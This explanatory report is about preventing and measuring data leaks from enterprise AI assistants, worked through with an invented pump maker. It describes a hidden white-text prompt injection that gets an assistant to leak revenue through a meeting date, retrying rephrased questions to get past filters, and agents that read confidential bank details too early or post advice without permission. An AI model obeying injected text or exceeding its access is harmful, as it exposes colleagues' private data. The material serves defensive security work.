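# Access control in enterprise AI systems: how few leaks are tolerable, how to prevent them and how to measure them

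## How access permissions work, and how an AI system can break them

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may read, change or use which information. Every large company uses it. Payroll staff can open salary records, lawyers can open the contract folder, and anyone can open the canteen menu. The software that stores this information checks each request against a record of who may have what. Companies now connect AI assistants, built on large language models, to the same stores, so that employees can ask questions in ordinary words and get answers drawn from mail, documents and databases. To be of much use, an assistant needs access to far more material than any one employee may see. The existing checks guard files and records, but they don't cover the assistant's answers, because each answer is new text that the model composes from whatever its input contained.

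Norwell, an invented company that makes industrial pumps, runs one AI assistant for its 20,000 employees. The assistant is connected to the shared files, mail and the personnel database, which holds salaries, appraisals and sick leave. In the simplest set-up, it signs in to all three with a single account of its own that can read everything. It can therefore draw on the same records when answering a purchasing clerk as when answering the head of personnel.

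### Permissions

Before a computer hands over a document, it has to establish who is asking and whether that person may have it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, calls the first step authentication, which means verifying the identity of whoever makes the request. The second step is authorization, which means granting access to certain information. A Norwell employee who signs in with a password and a code from their phone has authenticated, but that doesn't determine whether they are authorized to open the payroll folder.

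The simplest way to record an authorization is an access control list, which is attached to a document or record and names who may open it. Lists are easy to understand but go out of date. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for the US standards agency NIST, points out that the owner decides once, when adding a name, and that the decision stands until someone remembers to revisit it. People who change jobs gain the access of the new job and keep that of the old one.

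Role-based control grants permissions to roles rather than directly to people. Norwell defines a role called "payroll clerk", gives it access to the salary fields, and assigns people to it. When a clerk leaves, an administrator removes them from the role instead of searching thousands of access lists. But roles work poorly for rules with several conditions. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records, where access depends both on where a person is and on whether they have had recent privacy training. An administrator who has only roles must create one for each combination of conditions, so the number of roles grows rapidly.

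Attribute-based control evaluates a rule at the moment of the request instead of relying on assignments made in advance. The rule uses facts about the person, the object and the circumstances, such as the time of day. The guide's example is a rule that all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. Norwell might have a rule that a manager may read the salary of any employee whose "reports to" field names that manager. If the employee changes teams, updating that field changes who has access, and nobody has to edit a list. Hu and colleagues treat lists and roles as special cases of this scheme, in which identity or role is the only attribute that counts. The scheme requires considerable infrastructure to keep the attributes accurate.

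Whichever method a company uses, it must decide how much access to give. The usual answer is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the access their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this rule limits the damage an error can do and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Norwell's assistant breaks the rule because its account can read everything.

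The same tutorial recommends starting from no access and granting exceptions, rather than starting from open access and listing prohibitions, because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access lets in someone who should be kept out, and normal use may never reveal it. Likewise, employees report false denials, in which an AI assistant withholds something they are entitled to see, but someone who receives a colleague's salary has little reason to report it and may not even know that the figure was restricted.

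### The reference monitor

Permissions have no effect until some component enforces them. The classical account of that component comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its central idea is the reference monitor. Every time any program refers to data, to a device or to another program, a mechanism checks the reference against a list of what the user may do. Anderson made three demands of the mechanism:

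- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the checker can have whatever the checker protects.
- It must run on every access. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and the other two demands apply to them as well.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

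Anderson applied these demands to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a limited form of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not run on every access. Even if the supervisor is counted as the checker, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was also open to tampering, since several penetration exercises had already broken into it.

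Suppose Norwell relies on a language model to enforce permissions and lists in its instructions which departments may see what. The model fails the demand for verifiability by a far wider margin than GCOS III did, because it may have billions of parameters and no one can establish by analysis or testing how it will respond to every possible input. It also resists tampering poorly, because users and documents supply the text that steers it. A short piece of ordinary code that checks the user's permissions before opening a file might meet all three demands.

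Anderson acknowledged the concept's limits. It assumes that the system has identified its users correctly and that someone has secured the buildings and communication lines. It also controls only access to data, not what happens after a permitted reader passes the data on. Saltzer and Schroeder called control of this later stage "putting strings on information" and found few systems that attempted it. One of them, ADEPT, gave each new file the highest classification of any data that went into it. An AI assistant's answers need the same kind of control because they combine data from several sources.

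### The confused deputy

According to Anderson's report, the mechanism should limit a program to what is authorized "for the user on whose behalf the program is executed". This is hard when the program is an AI assistant that works for many people and has wide access of its own.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what became the standard example of a program misusing its permissions. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler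 had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

Every check worked as designed. The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's rights. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who started it, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare's engineers tried adding a command that let a program switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify one file and authorize its use. A user without a token for the billing file would then have none to pass to the compiler.

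Norwell's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy in set notation. Let R be the set of all (party, resource) pairs for which the permissions allow access. A confused deputy arises when (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent acts on the user's request anyway. In the paper's example, a user asks for all employee salaries through an agent that can query the personnel database. The user has authenticated properly and the agent is allowed to query the database, so checking each one separately reveals no problem.

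### Retrieval, fine-tuning and agents

Company data gets into an AI system's answers in several ways, and each can leak in its own way. The most common is retrieval, which searches company data for passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in such systems, describes the usual process. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. This search does not take permissions into account. If Norwell's clerk asks what a senior design engineer earns, the closest passage may well come from somebody's offer letter, and the model will use it to answer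 unless a check blocks it. Even a check that works perfectly will let the letter through if its owner mistakenly left it open to all staff. Restricted text can also leak from the stored documents, from the vector database, or from saved questions and answers, which another user's query may later retrieve.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training, after the general training is done, on a smaller set of documents, such as the company's own reports or code, so that it picks up the company's vocabulary and habits. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, illustrates the danger with Bob, who does not work in personnel but gets access to a model trained partly on the personnel department's files. The model may reproduce a passage about pay policy word for word or paraphrase it, even if Bob isn't trying to extract anything. The documents' access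 control lists do not carry over to the model's parameters, and no one can identify the part of the parameters that came from a given file. Training on several departments' data at once therefore removes the access restrictions between those departments.

An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as reading records, sending mail or making payments. The model produces a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it influences the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Like any assistant, an agent can disclose restricted data in its answers, but it can also email the data to the wrong person or copy it into a document that others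 can open. Surapani and colleagues argue that, for each action, the system must establish whose authority the agent is using and for what task. A valid credential shows only that the agent can get in. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, starts from the observation that sensitive data can leak without an attacker, when a user makes an entirely innocent request.

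### Prompt injection

Language models are also vulnerable to an unusual kind of attack called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. This can work because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Bhatt and colleagues give an example involving email. Bob, who has no access to Alice's mailbox or documents, emails her to suggest a meeting and asks her to choose a day. He adds an instruction in white text on a white background to look up Project X's revenue in millions and use that number as the date. When Alice asks her AI assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds a figure of $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong with it and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

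Alice was entitled to read every document the assistant opened, so a check on her permissions alone would have allowed them all. The problem is who receives the figure. Alice's manager could have sent the same sentence that Bob hid, and answering it would have been proper, so a filter can't easily tell the two requests apart by their wording. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a type of confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text gets the agent to use the authority of the person it works for. This view seems more useful because it directs attention to what the agent may fetch and for whom, which a company can control even while its models remain easy to fool.

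### Deterministic and probabilistic checks

A deterministic check is a permission check that ordinary code makes from recorded permissions, and it gives the same answer every time. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) uses one to establish the right answers for its tests of language models on databases. A request passes only if the user's role has permission to see every table and column the request touches. If a user can see the students table but not its email column, the check refuses any question about students' email addresses, however it is worded.

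A probabilistic check is made by a model or a statistical filter and is sometimes wrong. For example, a model might be given the same rule about tables and columns in prose and have to judge whether a request complies. Klisura and colleagues note that a model's output can change with the phrasing of a question, so a person who is refused can rephrase it and try again. Rephrasing does not change the result of an access control list check. If a filter misses a restricted passage once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent, a person who rephrases the question a hundred times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the actual figure will differ.

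If a recorded permission is wrong, a deterministic check will be wrong every time, for everybody the record covers. But an auditor can find such an error by reading the records, without guessing which phrasing will trigger it. A more serious limit is that the check only works for an identified person and an identified document or field. Once a model has combined six documents into a paragraph, the paragraph has no access control list. Bhatt and colleagues make this point about data loss prevention tools, which scan outgoing text for sensitive patterns. Such a tool can recognise text formatted like a bank account number, but it cannot determine whether a sentence derives from material that this particular reader isn't allowed to see. Deterministic checks should therefore run before restricted text enters the model's input or its training data.

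### What counts as a leak

A leak occurs when restricted information reaches a person who is not authorized to have it, through anything the AI system writes, shows, sends or stores. Saltzer and Schroeder call a release unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information. That reading makes sense here too, because a permission set wrongly by accident does not change what the owner wanted. Most disputes about whether something was a leak concern one of the terms in the definition above, and five cases at Norwell illustrate these terms.

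The purchasing clerk asks what a design engineer earns, and the assistant replies that the salary is $84,000. This is clearly a leak, regardless of why the clerk asked or whether the figure came from the database, an old email or the model's training.

The assistant might instead write that the engineer earns "somewhere in the low-to-mid eighties, a little more than the rest of the team". This reply copies no restricted text and contains no exact figure, but it is still a leak because the definition concerns information, not wording. The line is sometimes hard to draw. "Norwell pays its engineers competitively" is not a leak if the careers page says the same. A workable test is whether the reader has learned something the restriction was meant to withhold. Measuring leaks by searching answers for the original sentence will miss paraphrased leaks like this one.

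In the next case, the clerk asks about a supplier, Aldous Valve. The assistant declines to open a relevant file, but it reveals the planned acquisition by explaining that the clerk has no access to "Acquisition of Aldous Valve, board draft 3". Hu and colleagues include discovering an object among the operations that access control may have to prevent, along with reading and editing it. A restricted document's title, its folder name and sometimes even its existence can be restricted information.

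People disagree about whether an assistant leaks a fact when it infers it from files the user is allowed to read. Suppose the clerk is allowed to open two budget files. One lists the design team's yearly pay as $498,000, and the other, from a month later, lists it as $414,000. The only change in between was that one engineer left. When the clerk asks why costs fell, the assistant subtracts and answers that the departed engineer earned $84,000. This is a leak under the definition, because the answer gives the clerk a salary that the clerk is not allowed to know. One can fairly object that Norwell gave the clerk both files and that anyone could do the subtraction, but few people go through budgets this way, and the assistant will do it for anyone who asks.

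Leaks by inference need a different remedy from other leaks. Both file checks gave the correct result, so no check on single files could have stopped this one. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that people might work out protected data from statistics and indexes without accessing the data itself. In 2026, Surapani and colleagues still count aggregation, the combining of separately permitted pieces, among the main unsolved problems of agent authorization. Counting inferred facts separately from other leaks would help a company see whether its permission checks are working.

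Finally, an agent can break access permissions by reading a record, even if it never reports what it read. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a set of tests for agents in business settings, describes an accounts-payable agent that receives a request to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows the agent to open the recipient's confidential bank details only after someone has verified the recipient. A careful agent checks the verification, finds that it failed, and refuses the request. Another agent fetches the policy and the bank details together to save time, then discovers the failed verification and also refuses. *DEPUTYBENCH* counts the second agent's read as a violation, and premature reads like this made up most of the violations in the tests.

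Under this report's definition, this is an unauthorized read but not yet a leak, because no person has received the bank details. The access log records unauthorized reads, but measuring leaks requires checking what people receive. An unauthorized read can become a leak without anyone noticing. The bank details are now in the model's input, so the model may reveal them in answer to a later question in the same conversation. They may also be in the transcript. If Norwell saves transcripts to a support log that outside contractors can open, and a contractor reads the entry, the details have leaked even though the agent never mentioned them to the person who asked.

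## Setting the leak rate a company can tolerate

A leak rate such as 1% means little without the number of questions employees ask. Norwell's managers can more easily decide how many leaks a year they could accept, then divide by the number of questions asked in a year to get the rate. They have to choose the acceptable number of leaks themselves. The 2023 edition of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves the level of tolerable risk to each organization, and ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within a company, has the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

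### From leaks per year to a leak rate

Norwell's 20,000 employees each ask the assistant 5 questions a day, for a total of 100,000. Most are about things anyone at Norwell is allowed to know, such as travel rules or pump specifications. A question is at risk if the system could reach material that the asker, or another recipient of the answer, isn't allowed to see. If 1% of questions are at risk, that makes 1,000 a day and 250,000 in a year of 250 working days.

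The leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of at-risk questions. At a leak rate of 1%, the assistant leaks 10 times a day, or 2,500 times a year. If Norwell will accept only one leak a year, the rate can be at most 1 in 250,000, or 4 in a million. The general formula is:

tolerable leak rate = tolerable leaks per year ÷ (employees × questions per employee per day × working days per year × at-risk share)

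An assistant that handles 99% of at-risk questions safely would have to leak 2,500 times less often to meet this limit.

One leak a year is an average, so some years will be worse. If leaks occur independently, Norwell has a 37% chance of a year with none and a 26% chance of a year with two or more. To have a 95% chance of a year without any leak, it would need an average of about 0.05 leaks a year, or a leak rate of about 0.2 in a million. But leaks tend to come in clusters. If someone mistakenly gives all staff access to a folder of salary letters, the AI system may disclose salaries from it to 40 people before anyone notices. Norwell should record this as 40 leaks with one cause, because the number of leaks measures the harm and the number of causes shows how much there is to fix.

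The required rate depends heavily on the at-risk share, as the table shows for Norwell's 25 million questions a year.

| At-risk share | At-risk questions a year | Leaks a year at a 1% leak rate | Leak rate needed for one leak a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 250 | 40 in a million |
| 1% | 250,000 | 2,500 | 4 in a million |
| 5% | 1,250,000 | 12,500 | 0.8 in a million |
| 10% | 2,500,000 | 25,000 | 0.4 in a million |

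Norwell's 1% is an assumption, and a real company would have to estimate its own share. Published figures help only a little. Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that companies connect to their mail and shared files, accessed almost three million confidential records per organization in the first half of 2025, according to the data security vendor Concentric AI, cited in TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization*. Assistants evidently handle confidential data often, but the count includes lookups that don't involve at-risk questions, such as a personnel officer checking a salary as part of the job. A company could get a better estimate by sampling employees' questions, listing what the assistant could have retrieved for each, and comparing the list with what the asker may see.

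The system's design also changes the share. Suppose Norwell adds a permission check before retrieval that keeps the assistant from reaching restricted material in 99% of the cases where it previously could. At-risk questions fall from 250,000 to 2,500 a year. If the assistant still leaks on 1% of those, Norwell has 25 leaks a year instead of 2,500, although its leak rate is still 1%. Anyone comparing two designs should therefore test both on the same questions and compare the number of leaks as well as the rate.

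### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a supplier tells Norwell that 99.99% of its assistant's answers contain no leak. At 100,000 questions a day, that means 10 leaks a day. Only 1% of those questions, or 1,000 a day, could have led to a leak, so the leak rate on at-risk questions is 1%. The supplier's figure looks far better because it divides by all questions. As a share of all questions, Norwell's limit of one leak a year is 1 in 25 million. A buyer who is offered a percentage should ask what the supplier divided by and how it decided which questions were at-risk.

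A company can also count leaks per user-year, where one user-year is one employee using the assistant for a year. Norwell's limit is then one leak per 20,000 user-years. This measure shows how often employees will encounter leaks. At a 1% leak rate there is one leak a year for every eight employees, so most people at Norwell would soon know somebody who had seen one. But the figure also rises when people use the assistant more. If employees go from 5 questions a day to 10, leaks per user-year double even though the software is no worse.

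Agents complicate the count because one request can trigger many steps. An agent that compiles a weekly report might open 40 records and mail the result to a whole department. If each record has a 4-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, the request has a chance of about 160 in a million. A company that sets its limit per request has to divide it among the steps. A limit adequate for an assistant that only answers questions may be far too loose once it compiles reports.

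### Accidental leaks and deliberate attempts

All of these calculations assume that employees are not looking for secrets. Someone who wants a colleague's salary will keep trying, and can type 100 questions in an afternoon. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Suppose 20 of Norwell's employees, one in a thousand, each make 100 deliberate attempts in a year. About 13 of them will succeed at least once, and together they will cause around 20 leaks, far fewer than the 2,500 accidental ones. But a deliberate leak is likely to do more damage than a figure that turns up in an answer about something else, because it goes to someone who wanted it and chose whose information to seek.

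To keep the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts below 1%, the chance per attempt must be below about 1 in 10,000. Norwell's rate of 4 in a million easily meets that limit, giving 100 attempts only a 0.04% chance of at least one success. But a program that made a million attempts would have a 98% chance. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells software for monitoring agents, argues in John's *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) that designers of enterprise systems assumed enough friction would put off curious employees, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

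A real attacker's attempts are not independent. A filter that always catches a certain kind of request will stop the thousandth try as well as the first, but an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can reuse it and share it, with a success rate close to 100%. The average leak rate over ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to the risk from attacks. Norwell needs a separate limit for them, such as "an employee who tries for a day has less than a 1% chance of obtaining a colleague's salary". It can also make attempts harder to repeat by capping the number of questions and having someone look into a run of refusals, though neither measure affects accidental leaks.

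### Separate limits for different kinds of data

A single limit of one leak a year applies equally to project schedules and medical records, even though leaking a medical record is more serious. Companies already grade their incidents by severity. At Meta, an AI agent posted advice on an internal forum without permission. An engineer followed it, and engineers without authorization could then see large amounts of company data for over two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Companies can apply the same kind of grading in advance by setting a limit for each class of data. Norwell might divide its 250,000 at-risk questions as follows.

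| Class of data | At-risk questions a year | Tolerable leaks | Tolerable leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and appraisals | 40,000 | 1 a year | 25 in a million |
| Health and sick leave | 8,000 | 1 in 10 years | 12.5 in a million |
| Unannounced deals | 2,000 | 1 in 20 years | 25 in a million |
| Ordinary project files | 200,000 | 50 a year | 250 in a million |

Norwell tolerates one-twentieth as many leaks about deals as about pay, but both classes need the same leak rate because employees rarely ask about deals. The limit for project files is ten times as high as for pay. In total, Norwell now accepts about 51 leaks a year, nearly all of them minor. The single limit of 4 in a million would have required great effort to protect meeting notes.

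The classes also differ in how long the information stays sensitive and whom a leak hurts. News of the plan to buy Aldous Valve is dangerous only until Norwell announces the purchase, so the files can move to a looser class that day. A diagnosis stays private for life, and leaking one may also oblige the company to notify the authorities. A leaked salary mostly hurts the engineer who earns it and the manager who then has to explain it to the rest of the team. The people harmed are often not those who benefit from the assistant, so the department that runs it should not set the limits alone. Personnel should have a say in the limits for pay and health information, and the legal department in those for deals.

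Classes have to be based on the information itself, because a file's label may not match its contents. A project file can contain an email that mentions someone's surgery. If the assistant repeats this to a colleague, Norwell has leaked health information, however the file is labelled.

### Weighing leaks against false denials

Norwell could bring its leaks to zero by switching the assistant off. Anything short of that involves a trade-off, because a stricter filter usually also refuses more questions that it should have answered. A simple formula puts both errors on the same scale:

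expected yearly cost = (leaks × average cost of a leak) + (false denials × average cost of a false denial)

Suppose Norwell's present filter lets through 1% of at-risk questions and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the other 24.75 million. A stricter setting that let through 0.1% and wrongly refused 1% would prevent 2,250 leaks a year but cause 222,750 more false denials, or 99 for each leak prevented. If each false denial costs $5, because the employee spends a few minutes finding the document or asking someone for it, the additional denials cost about $1.1 million a year. The stricter setting pays for itself if the average leak costs more than $495. A salary leak probably costs more than that, but a leak of most project files probably costs less, which is another reason to set the limits by class.

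The same reasoning applies to a single answer. Let p be the probability that the asker is not entitled to the material. Withholding it costs less on average when p × (cost of a leak) is greater than (1 − p) × (cost of a false denial). If leaking salary data costs $50,000 and a false denial costs $5, the assistant should withhold the data whenever p is above about 1 in 10,000. For a project file whose leak would cost $500, the threshold is about 1%. To apply this rule to salaries, a model would have to estimate p accurately at levels near 1 in 10,000, which is a strong argument for deciding such cases from recorded permissions instead.

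An access system can also challenge a request instead of allowing or denying it outright. In Google's plan, which *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) sets out, a challenge asks the user to explain why they need the file, touch a security key, or get approval from a manager or the document's owner. If a challenge costs 50 cents in employee time and a false denial costs $5, replacing the 222,750 extra refusals with challenges would cut their cost from $1.1 million to about $110,000. But the challenge has to address the reason the request is in doubt. Touching a security key confirms the purchasing clerk's identity, but the clerk still has no right to see the engineer's salary. Asking the document's owner would establish whether the clerk may see it, though this takes up a second person's time.

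The hardest cost to estimate is the loss of the assistant. If the assistant saves Norwell $20 million a year, and each leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading management to switch it off for a year, each leak adds an expected cost of $20,000 to the direct harm. If the chance is 1 in 10, the added cost is $2 million, and even a leak from a dull project file is worth spending heavily to prevent. The tolerable leak rate therefore depends a good deal on how easily people lose trust in the assistant.

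### What is known about lost trust

Several organizations have withdrawn or restricted an AI tool over data exposure, in some cases without any reported leak. In March 2024 the US House of Representatives removed Copilot from its Windows devices. Its cybersecurity office cited the threat of House data leaking to cloud services the House had not approved (Axios, *Scoop*, 2024). Within days, the official who had ordered the removal announced a review of a version made to a stricter government standard (Bloomberg Government, *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers*, 2024). The House later decided to offer Copilot to members and staff (PYMNTS, *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers*). In June 2026 Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention policy and the risk of sensitive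 information being exposed in Anthropic's systems, according to Okemwa's *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (2026). Both organizations were worried about data reaching a supplier, and the reaction to a leak between colleagues may be different.

Meta provides a case of exposure between colleagues, although the tool was not an assistant. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI. Meta paused the program on 22 June 2026 because anyone at the company could read some of the data, which reportedly included private conversations and performance data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The program was still suspended two months later. The exposure alone may not explain the suspension, because trust was already low and more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against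 the program, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026).

In October 2026 Meta also stopped a feature for sharing chats with its Muse AI. Researchers had found thousands of shared chats in public internet records, some with data on employees' absences, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026). Meta withdrew only that feature. Norwell could likewise disconnect the personnel database after a pay leak and leave the rest of the assistant running. The cost of lost trust would then be much smaller than $20 million.

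Surveys cover many more organizations, but most come from companies that sell a remedy. CoreView, which sells software for cleaning up permissions in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, surveyed 279 people responsible for IT and security. Its July 2026 announcement of the results, *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot*, reports that 66% of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential data. The share was 73% among top executives and vice presidents and 60% among managers.

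According to the announcement, 73% of respondents also worry that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead describes the 73% as the share of delaying organizations that gave this worry as their reason. If Palmer is right, about 48% of all the organizations surveyed delayed for that reason, fewer than the two-thirds in the headline.

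ShareGate, another vendor of tools for managing Microsoft 365, the office software that includes Copilot, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders and got very different results. Human Resources Director's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 93% of their organizations had deployed Copilot at least partly, and that 29% of respondents said AI tools had already surfaced sensitive internal data the tools should not have been able to reach. The exposed data included customer records in 36% of cases and personnel records in 30%. Both surveys can be right, since an organization may delay Copilot and deploy it later, or deploy it in one department and hold it back in another. Each vendor may also have found respondents who resembled its customers.

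ShareGate's figures are the best evidence that a leak does not always end a deployment. If both percentages refer to the same organizations, at least 22% of them have had an exposure and use Copilot. The survey does not show how many others had an exposure and gave up on Copilot, or how many employees at those organizations heard about it. A further 8% did not know whether they had had an exposure. People don't lose trust over a leak that nobody notices, so the figures may partly reflect poor detection.

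Security is also only one reason why companies hesitate. Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, found that oversharing and security concerns significantly affected Copilot deployments. Goss, Cain and Roth report that only 6% of the organizations it surveyed had finished their pilot and were moving to large-scale deployment. But Moore (2025), in *Gartner*, quotes one of the firm's analysts saying that most organizations were waiting to see where Copilot "makes sense", because the return on investment was hard to show. An executive who doubts that the assistant is worth its price also has an incentive to mention security. Employees may see things differently from their employers, as respondents told Goss and colleagues that 90% of employees would fight to keep their access.

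Many companies adopted AI tools without first checking how exposed their data was. *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* (Schafer, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers by Syskit, another vendor. In it, 76% had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, while 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions beforehand. BlackFog, which sells software against data theft, found that 47% of security leaders had experienced exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure*, says BlackFog's survey was mainly about data employees put into such tools, so the 47% should not be added to or compared with ShareGate's 29%.

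None of these figures shows how many leaks it takes for people to stop trusting an assistant. They record fears, incidents and decisions, but not the number of questions asked, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. Norwell can collect better evidence from its own employees. After an incident, it can compare how often people in the affected department use the assistant with their earlier use and with use in other departments. It can also ask the owners of restricted data whether they would still connect it to the assistant. Their trust matters most for the assistant's usefulness, because if personnel withdraws its database, the assistant can no longer answer questions from it, even if many clerks keep using the assistant.

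### Zero tolerance and error budgets

Bhatt and colleagues reject the idea of a tolerable leak rate. They argue that only deterministic enforcement of permissions can reliably prevent leaks, both when a company fine-tunes a model and when the model answers, and that filters on inputs and outputs leave an adversary a non-negligible chance of success. They also object to differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any single item in the training data can affect the model's behaviour. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, but a model usually needs a large ε, meaning a loose limit, to remain useful. Protecting a whole department's related records also takes more noise than protecting one record. Even with differential privacy, the company would be accepting some leakage in advance. Bhatt and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product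 that uses their approach, though their argument doesn't depend on the product.

"In application security, 99% is a failing grade," writes Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", because attackers will keep looking until they find the remaining 1%. Willison made the same point about products that claim to catch 95% of attacks in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into handing over the data, so Willison advises removing one of them, usually the way out, instead of trying to recognise every attack.

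Willison was responding to an article in *The Economist* that argues for tolerances. Victorian engineers built their bridges stronger than necessary because they could not be sure of the quality of their iron, and the article recommends that people who build on unpredictable language models do the same. Willison accepts this for software in general but not for security, where attackers search for weak points. Several filters in a row do reduce accidental leaks. If three filters each miss 1% of leaks and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a million. But they give no protection once an attacker finds a phrasing that gets past all three.

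Teams that run online services use error budgets: a team that promises 99.9% availability can use the other 0.1% for faults and upgrades. The first argument for applying this idea to leaks is that companies without any AI have leaks too. People send mail to the wrong address, and administrators make mistakes. In a press release carried by Kota Radio, CoreView reports that 45% of large organizations have had a security or compliance incident in Microsoft 365 because of a wrong setting. Ordinary code also has bugs, and one of them let Copilot summarize confidential emails in February 2026 despite a policy that should have blocked it. If the alternative to an AI assistant already leaks, demanding zero leaks from the assistant alone may leave a company with a worse system.

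This argument also applies to deterministic checks, because the recorded permissions can be wrong, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Norwell's check works perfectly, but in 0.1% of at-risk questions the asker can open the restricted file because its permissions let in more people than the owner intended. Norwell will then have up to 250 leaks a year, even though its designed-in leak rate is zero. According to ShareGate, the usual cause of the exposures in its survey was that Copilot followed permissions that were already there.

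Much of the disagreement goes away once a company separates the leaks its design allows from those caused by mistakes. A filter that misses 1% of restricted passages will do so every day, so a company that relies on it alone has accepted those leaks in advance, whereas a wrong permission can be found and corrected for good. It makes sense for Norwell to accept no leaks by design of pay, health or deal data, but to tolerate leaks from wrong permissions and bugs up to a set limit. It also needs a rule for what happens when it reaches that limit, since otherwise the limit would have no effect. After a second pay leak in a year, for example, it might connect no new data until it has found the cause of both.

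Valente and Zalewski's plan for Google has a similar structure. Fixed rules set minimum restrictions that no AI judgement can override, and a model can add more based on behaviour and context. An unreliable model can therefore cause false denials, but its mistakes do not grant access that the fixed rules deny.

The choice between zero tolerance and an error budget is still disputed for tasks that have no deterministic check. Checking files one at a time would not have stopped the assistant from working out the departed engineer's salary by subtracting one budget total from another. Under zero tolerance, Norwell would have to keep at least one of those budget files from the assistant, along with any other files that together reveal a salary, and nobody can list all such combinations. With an error budget, it could leave the files connected, add a filter that looks for inferred salaries, and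 count the ones that get through. Norwell would then be accepting a risk on behalf of the engineer, who never agreed to it. For pay, removing the budget files that show such small teams seems better, since few employees need them. The filter is enough for project schedules, where an inference that gets through might reveal that a pump will be two weeks late.

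## Relying on models and filters to withhold restricted data

Norwell could let its assistant read everything and rely on the model to withhold whatever the person asking isn't allowed to see. This is the easiest design to build, because nobody has to connect the assistant to the permission records of each data store. But the model, or whatever checks its output, must then fail on no more than about 4 in a million at-risk questions. In published tests, even recent models usually fail on between 1% and 50% of cases. Those tests use difficult cases, so the gap between the actual and required failure rates is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still very large.

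### Agents that must check before they read

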